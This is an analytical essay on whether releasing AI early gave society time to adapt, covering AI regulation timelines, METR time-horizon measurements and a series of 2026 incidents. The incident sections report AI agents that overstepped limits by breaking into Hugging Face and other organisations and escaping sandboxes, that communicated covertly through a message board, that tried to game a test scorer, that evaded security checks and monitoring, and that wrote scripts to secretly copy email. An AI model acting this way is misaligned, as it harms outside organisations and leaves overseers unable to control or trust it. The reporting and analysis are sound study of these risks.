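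The institutes could start work on agents sooner than legislatures because they needed no new law. In January 2025, the American institute reported that its own new attacks hijacked an agent based on Claude far more often than previously known attacks did. The institute was slower on standards, starting an initiative for agents in early 2026, more than a year after Anthropic released its first model that could use a computer.

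The British government said in 2024 that it would legislate on the most powerful AI models, but more than two years later it had not introduced a bill. Existing regulators have filled some of the gap. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has told firms that they remain responsible for any AI system they use, including one they bought, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or invest. It asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments ordered by agents at all, and warned technology companies that their agents may need a licence. These expectations are more specific about agents than anything in the AI Act, but they cover only finance.

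The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so the states have acted first. California's governor vetoed a bill on advanced models, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

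SB 53 covers some harm that a model causes without meaningful human oversight, but a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that emptied one customer's bank account would cause far less harm than either threshold. California also passed a law specifically about chatbots, SB 243. It regulates companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners, and took effect on the same day as SB 53.

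### Which came first

| Date | Rules and institutions | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | |
| 30 November 2022 | | ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | | ChatGPT plugins and Auto-GPT |
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce safety institutes | Custom GPTs |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | |
| 22 October 2024 | | Claude's computer use |
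| 23 January 2025 | | Operator |
| February 2025 | The AI Act's first bans apply | Claude Code |
| 17 July 2025 | | ChatGPT agent |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties on general-purpose models apply | |
| November 2025 | | First version of OpenClaw |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 and SB 243 take effect | |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus postpones the EU's high-risk duties | |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models; disclosure duties apply | |
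| 11 November 2026 | The Commission proposes rules for shopping agents | |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | |
| 2 December 2027 | EU high-risk duties apply to listed uses | |
| 2 August 2028 | EU high-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products | |

Lawmakers had finished the text of the AI Act before the first computer-using agent came out. But when ChatGPT agent was released, only a few bans and some AI literacy requirements applied. The duties on general-purpose models took effect just 16 days later, though the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The high-risk duties will start more than three years after the release of Claude's computer use.

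### Whether chatbots made these rules possible

Defenders of early release can argue that these rules, though late, would not exist without ChatGPT. Their best evidence is the chapter on general-purpose models, which was missing from the 2021 proposal but became one of the main parts of the final law. It is also the part that applies best to agents. If public experience of chatbots produced that chapter, the chatbot years gave Europe rules that are useful for agents.

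The timing of the AI Act gives limited support to the claim that releasing chatbots first bought time. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, and it already contained provisions on general-purpose AI that officials must have written earlier. The Parliament's version, from June 2023, went further by setting duties for the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Chatbots therefore probably made the rules stronger and more specific, but lawmakers had seen the problem without them. The case for ChatGPT's influence is stronger for the safety institutes and the state laws, since governments had shown little interest in testing advanced models before 2023.

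The rules mostly arrived after agents, as critics can point out, but not all of them were written for chatbots. SB 243 was written for chatbots, while the high-risk part of the AI Act was written with older, narrower software in mind, such as programs that score loan applications. That part suits both chatbots and agents poorly because they can do many different things. Lawmakers had a chance to notice this and rewrite it after watching people use ChatGPT for everything from homework to legal advice, but they added a separate chapter instead.

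Much of this failure came from the period being too short, so the argument's second condition was not met. The AI Act will have taken about 80 months to get from the Commission's proposal to the start of the main high-risk duties. Less than 23 months passed between the releases of ChatGPT and Claude's computer use. If the EU had started on the day ChatGPT came out and worked at the same speed, those duties would begin in the summer of 2029. Even without the 16-month postponement, the Act would have taken about 64 months, which is still far too slow.

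Bodies that already had legal powers did better. The code of practice took less than a year to write, and Britain's financial regulator could give firms guidance on agents without waiting for Parliament. A government that expects more surprises of this kind would be wise to give regulators broad powers early and let them fill in the details as products appear. The drawback is that elected lawmakers decide less and companies have more chances to influence the details. The Commission's evaluation unit, which has 36 people, would also need many more staff.

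## Incidents with unreleased agents in 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, so no one could have learned how it behaves from a public release.

The argument for early release included little about internal deployment of this kind. When Altman compared public releases with secret work in 2023, he did not discuss what a system might do while only the company was using it.

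### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so it had switched some safeguards off to see the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some tasks may have no solution. About 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack were among those 198.

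The attack involved two models. OpenAI's technical report describes the main one as a research prototype, trained for persistence and for working with other agents, which only a small number of staff used. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold but ran here with reduced safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), when OpenAI first admitted its part in the attack, it called the prototype a pre-release model, which made it sound like a future product. The technical report, published five weeks later, says OpenAI did not intend to release it.

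OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

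Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. Many had already worked out the answer but believed the test's scorer would also check how they got it. They hoped material on Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues thought this mattered more than stealing answers, while OpenAI put more weight on the agents' attempts to look up solutions. The agents had no need to fool the scorer, because OpenAI's version didn't check how they got their answers.

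Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and some of them refused to take part. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board after the attack began quickly joined in.

Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their own systems, which the agents had also broken into. On 20 July the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

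The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories, some internal data and credentials for several services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

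The agents mostly wanted information about a test, but they had gained the ability to change Hugging Face's private source code. Other companies build products on what they download from the site, so a group with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done far more harm than these agents did.

### Warnings from May to July

Smaller incidents of the same kind had come first. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes and found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to the agents' message board and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. The company made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.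 The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July.

In 2023 OpenAI had promised to learn from experience and correct problems quickly. In May and June 2026 it saw warning signs while the stakes were fairly low, but did not act on them in time. OpenAI concedes that some of the signs "should have triggered an earlier response". The leaders who handled the July failure did not understand why the message board mattered, although another team had seen an agent using it in May.

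OpenAI also had safeguards at the time that might have prevented the attack. After the incident, it built a test of how often models try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that its monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is about the monitors it used in late August, after it had studied the attack, so the July version might have done worse.

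These results give some support to the case for early release. Safeguards that OpenAI developed for its public products apparently also restrain a very persistent research model, which suggests that lessons from release carry over. But OpenAI used these safeguards to protect its customers and left them off in the test. It had a good reason to turn off the filters that block hacking, since the test measures hacking, but much less reason to leave out monitoring, which doesn't change the score.

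### OpenAI's long-running model

On 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The post describes problems with an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the task's public rules said to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and submitted the results there. Earlier models had given up at that point.

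This did no obvious harm. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several used its method to set new records. One of the later entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the OpenAI model's submission.

In another case, the model evaded a security check while trying to get other systems' private solutions. OpenAI stopped staff from using the model, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, since each step can look harmless alone. It then restored limited access and, by the time of the post, had seen no serious evasion in several weeks of renewed use. OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

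OpenAI seems to have handled this model well, but it used the term differently than in 2023, when it meant release to the public. This time only people inside OpenAI used the model, and everyone else heard about the problem after OpenAI had dealt with it. OpenAI learned something, but nobody outside had a chance to adapt. The lesson also did not spread throughout the company, since OpenAI was running ExploitGym without its reasoning monitors that same summer.

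### Cases at other companies

Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during tests Anthropic had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the tests dated back to April and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios.

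Similar incidents have happened during outside testing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen agents from both companies take unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to make its test more realistic. OpenAI also described a case at Irregular, a security company that tests its models, where a configuration mistake gave agents internet access.

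The main case involving Google also began with an outside tester. Trajectory Labs told agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of the agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the nonprofit that owns the real problems. Epoch noticed and set up a decoy and a message line for them. Within three hours it had received 36,411 requests and 487 messages, according to the Russian-language article *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* on andreyex.ru. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch could not confirm. Business Today reported that Google had announced the model on 30 September, so it was already publicly known, though access was restricted.

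Two other OpenAI cases became public in September. One of its agents had hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. OpenAI also said it was investigating agents that had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites during the summer. In one incident, agents found keys that gave access to Department of Education data but collected only public information, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

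| Incident | Status of the agents | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Under test; one model never meant for release, the other on sale but tested with fewer safeguards | 5 days from Hugging Face, 10 from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's long-running model | In limited internal use and under test | At least several weeks |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Under test | Three to four months for the earliest tests |
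| Meta's hacking of real systems | Under test before release | Unclear |
| Australian healthcare database | Unclear | Unclear; the case emerged in September |
| American government websites | Unclear | Weeks to months |
| Epoch AI's website | Under test by an outside company; access to the model had begun | 27 days |

The public learned of the Hugging Face incident soonest, and Hugging Face itself was the first to disclose it. An organisation that doesn't notice an intrusion depends on the developer to look for it and report it. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

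That number may grow. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Some may turn out to be minor, so this is a poor estimate of the number of break-ins, but even a small share would be far more than the cases that have become public.

### The pauses

Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in its research clusters for certain work, including runs that could execute code. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" while it improved security. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that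 OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when the company announced this on 18 August. OpenAI restarted that run ten days later, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, 44 days after admitting its part in the July attack. It had delayed Astra for more safety testing, and it limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. But Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The reasoning monitors that OpenAI says would have caught the attack may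 therefore work less well on Astra.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally. The public learned of the pause later that week, hours after OpenAI disclosed the incidents involving government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to those incidents. OpenAI said it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

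OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In this case, testing caught the problem before the public used the model.

During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents broke out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. It said the agents had found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden them from its monitors. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood had reported weaknesses from a review earlier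 in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI has since acknowledged that unreleased models need their own protections. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* pointed out that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. The following month, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release to customers. On the same day, the company disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspected, without being sure, that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt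 injection, which is a safeguard for public agents.

### Asking for time

In 2026 OpenAI's leaders described a way to give society time without relying on gradual release. A month before the attack, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI developers in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They wanted the world to be able to act together, including by "slowing frontier development when needed, so societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace".

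This is a concession that society may fall behind even if developers release their systems gradually. The proviso in the 2023 text covered only deployment, whereas the June plan covered development, which can continue for months without a release. The plan also leaves the decision to an organisation that nobody has set up.

More calls for a slower pace followed the attack, including a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, asked for a slowdown to gain "an extra year or two". IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reported his warning that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July attack is weak evidence for this forecast, because taking over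 the internet would be much harder than breaking into one company. But if Amodei is even roughly right about the timing, watching each new product come out will not give society the time it needs.

OpenAI's two pauses in training lasted about 25 days in total, or 7% of a year. They were useful, and expensive by OpenAI's account, but the company used them to repair its own systems. Very few legislatures, schools or hospitals could have prepared for agents in that time, even if they had known about the second pause from the day it began.

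### How much the defence can claim

A defender of iterative deployment can say that 2026 went roughly as hoped. The known harm was limited, and Hugging Face recovered. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It published a detailed and embarrassing report, let in outside investigators, stopped training twice and gave up a product launch. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. It is better for developers to discover that agents can cooperate against instructions while those agents are mainly pursuing high test scores than later, when they may be much more capable.

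The recovery supports part of the argument for early release, because Hugging Face could defend itself partly because a capable model had been released to the public. The company had to reconstruct about 17,600 recorded events and wanted an AI model to help. Safeguards on released commercial models hindered this work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

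People who used ChatGPT agent in 2025 had chosen to use it and could read Altman's warning, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The earlier releases also gave outsiders little idea of what was coming. Even a company that had studied every OpenAI product up to GPT-5.6 Sol could not have seen hundreds of agents without safeguards organise an attack, because the released models had their safeguards on and each did a customer's work.

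Cotra, one of the three investigators, was less confident that there would be time to use the lesson. Writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI's trouble monitoring Astra makes her concern more plausible, because later warning signs could go unnoticed.

Outsiders also depend on developers for most of what they know. Wijk and colleagues had a total of six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at one week of events, and had to let the company remove any non-public information from their report. They took no payment and said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* still found the terms far too restrictive, and proposed that serious incidents trigger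 compulsory investigations with the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. Unlike release, such investigations would let other companies and governments learn from a model they never get to use.

California and eleven other states are suing OpenAI over its alleged lack of safety measures, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. In its complaint, dated 17 November, California cites the Hugging Face attack and asks for civil penalties. If the states win, developers will have a stronger financial reason to protect outsiders from models they don't plan to sell.

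## How fast agents arrived, and whether ChatGPT's release hastened them

OpenAI launched ChatGPT about 43 months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. People who defend early release count those months as time gained, while critics reply that ChatGPT made agents arrive sooner and may have left society with less time overall. Launch dates and ability tests show fairly well how fast agents arrived, but it is much harder to say how fast they would have arrived without ChatGPT.

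### The pace by product

| Release | Date | Days after ChatGPT | Days after the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins | 23 March 2023 | 113 | 113 |
| Claude's computer use | 22 October 2024 | 692 | 579 |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | 785 | 93 |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 960 | 175 |
| First version of OpenClaw | November 2025 | about 1,090 | about 130 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | about 1,200 | about 110 |
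| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 1,373 | about 175 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1,448 | 75 |

After Claude's computer use, no gap between launches in the table is longer than about six months. The gaps did not shrink steadily, though, and adding Claude Code or dropping OpenClaw would change them. The safest conclusion is that launches came much closer together after October 2024.

On the day it launched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI announced that Operator's separate website would close within weeks. A researcher who began a one-year study of Operator on the day Operator launched would have finished after it was discontinued. The latest upgrade came after an even shorter gap. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, beat the older model on a test of multi-step professional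 work at less than a third of the cost.

### The pace by ability

Time horizons do not depend on what a company decides to call an agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures them. METR has a suite of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it paid skilled people to do the task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then gives a model tools and a scaffold, runs it six times on each task, and fits a curve to the results. The curve gives the model's chance of success as

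*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *β* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task.

A horizon measures how hard a task an agent can complete, though people often take it for the time an agent can run unattended. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic saying in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours. The best Claude model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a given task can be much higher or lower. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed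 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table below uses METR's January 2026 update (METR, 2026), its later measurement of Claude Mythos Preview, and rounded figures for GPT-3.5, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the first model behind ChatGPT | November 2022 | about 30 seconds |
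| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026, when METR tested it | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew at least 274-fold in the three years between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, doubling about every four and a half months.

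Over a longer period the pace was slower. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. After the January update, *METR Time Horizons* put growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The pace has probably quickened, but how much depends on which models and years are included.

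The pace of progress surprised even people who study it professionally. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a low estimate of 15 and a high of 40. By early March Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

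### How far to trust the horizons

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose from about 137 minutes to 214. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% error shifts a model's place on the trend by less than six weeks.

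The lack of hard tasks is a much bigger problem. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could not determine the limit of its ability, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a rate of one doubling every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, which is why the Mythos Preview figure is only a lower bound.

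Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of METR's tasks extremely unrealistic and criticises METR for relying on a small, biased sample of human testers. Software scores every answer, no task involves other agents, and very few tasks penalise a single mistake. The last limitation matters most here, because an agent that makes one wrong payment may do more damage than a chatbot that gives ten wrong answers, and a rising horizon does not show that such mistakes are becoming rarer. METR acknowledges much of this, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar trends but very different horizons.

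A statistical check casts doubt on the steady pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models took 21 months, from GPT-4 to o1, to cross most of the easy stretch. They then went from 40 minutes to at least 16 hours in about 15 months. If Fithian is right, the chart understates how much progress sped up after 2024.

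METR published newer measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

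### A rule that takes 36 months

Suppose a government needs 36 months to write a rule and bring it into force. In that time, agents' horizons would grow about 35-fold if they doubled every seven months, and 512-fold if they doubled every four. In February 2025 the best agents, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could manage one-hour tasks. If officials had started drafting then, the rule would apply to agents that could manage 35-hour tasks on the slower trend, or tasks that would take a person three months of full-time work on the faster one. Horizons doubled at least four times in the first 13 months after that date, which is faster than either trend.

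By this measure, the argument's second condition, that the adaptation period is long enough, looks impossible to meet for any rule that depends on what agents can currently do. An official thinking of one-hour tasks might require companies to review an agent's work every hour, but few would comply for a 500-hour task. Rules about consequences stay useful for longer. A duty to obtain consent before spending someone's money, for example, makes as much sense for a very capable agent as for a weak one. Lawmakers can therefore partly make up for a short adaptation period by writing rules of this kind, although they still have to finish them in time.

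### The case that there was enough time

The same dates also support a less alarming reading. More than two years passed between ChatGPT and Operator, a long time for people to get used to a new kind of software. Adoption then lagged behind what agents could do, as the drop in ChatGPT agent's users showed. After the Mythos Preview result, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

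Companies have reason to hesitate. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also from November, used data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work to estimate agents' 80% horizons there. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's tests were 33 and 41 times higher.

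A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If ability at real work trails test scores by that much but grows at the same rate, society has about 20 months more than the tests suggest with a four-month doubling time, or 35 months more with a seven-month doubling time. The essay argues that the gap is widening, which would give society even longer.

However, agents also improved at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. At roughly these success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, so progress on this messier measure was at least as fast as METR's slower trend.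 These are OpenAI's estimates of its own agents' success, and the results varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for one kind of coding.

The slow-adoption argument is strongest for harms that spread with ordinary use, such as job losses or bungled purchases. It is weaker for accidents like the Hugging Face attack, which needed only one company running many agents. AI companies are also among the heaviest users of agents. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up 62% in a month.

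### Money and rivals after ChatGPT

The argument's fifth condition is that releasing chatbots must not shorten the adaptation period. GPT-4 was too weak to make a good agent, so ChatGPT could hasten useful agents mainly by bringing in new money and stronger competition, which would help models improve faster.

Competitors and investors moved quickly after ChatGPT's release. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's launch. Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, private investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while private investment in AI as a whole fell.

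*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described a new sense of urgency at large technology companies after ChatGPT's release. It contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was criticising a company she helped to oversee. The report shows that competitors hurried to release products, but it is weaker evidence that they trained better models sooner than they otherwise would have.

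Some of the money would probably have come without ChatGPT. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT, and investors would have noticed GPT-4 too. The eightfold rise also includes investment in companies that make pictures or marketing copy and have little to do with agents.

### Spending time now to have more later

Alexander argued in 2023 that OpenAI was using up time that safety researchers needed. He also gave the best reasons he could think of for doing so, which he pieced together from other debates because OpenAI had not given them.

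One reason is the race between developers. Suppose responsible companies are two years ahead of reckless ones. They can slow down for two years without losing control of the pace, but only once. If they keep going at full speed for now, researchers can spend those two years on dangerous systems instead of early chatbots.

Another reason is that a frightening accident would make governments and companies take AI seriously. Fast progress now might bring that accident five years, rather than five months, before the most dangerous systems arrive. He also considered a version of the overhang argument.

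Alexander doubted all of this. A company can use its lead later only if it keeps it, and he pointed out that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. Small startups had matched OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, just as quickly. The plan also depends on companies becoming cautious at the right moment after racing for years, and on governments responding sensibly to the accident.

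Later events mostly support Alexander's view of the lead. Anthropic beat OpenAI to a computer-using agent less than two years after ChatGPT seemed to put OpenAI far ahead. The frightening accident arguably came in July 2026, and developers responded with pauses and calls for a slower pace. But Dario Amodei's warning about a more destructive swarm of agents is uncomfortably close to the version Alexander feared, in which there are months to prepare instead of years.

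### The history nobody can observe

The replies to the charge that ChatGPT hastened agents all depend on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Every large developer saw the release, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. A few pieces of evidence come close enough to such a comparison to be useful.

What rivals had built by 2022 best supports the reply that they were already close. When OpenAI announced plugins, it said that its browser drew on earlier work, including its own WebGPT, DeepMind's GopherCite, Meta's BlenderBot 2 and Google's LaMDA 2. So all the main competitors had already worked on connecting language models to outside information. Anthropic also had a strong model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions that METR's recent investigation of the company included a 2022 model that Anthropic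 never released.

But a company that has a model may still choose not to sell it. Google and Anthropic were both holding back in 2022, and they might have continued for months or years if OpenAI had held back too. They were close enough to OpenAI that somebody would probably have released a good chatbot before long, but the race might have been slower.

Time horizons began growing faster in early 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. If ChatGPT had sped up research at once, the change should have come in 2023. The delay is about what one would expect if ChatGPT's success paid for chips and data centres that took a year or more to come into use. The timing also fits the growing use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The same analysis predicts that progress will slow again once that training takes up a large share of computing budgets. The two explanations overlap, because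 the training also needed funding.

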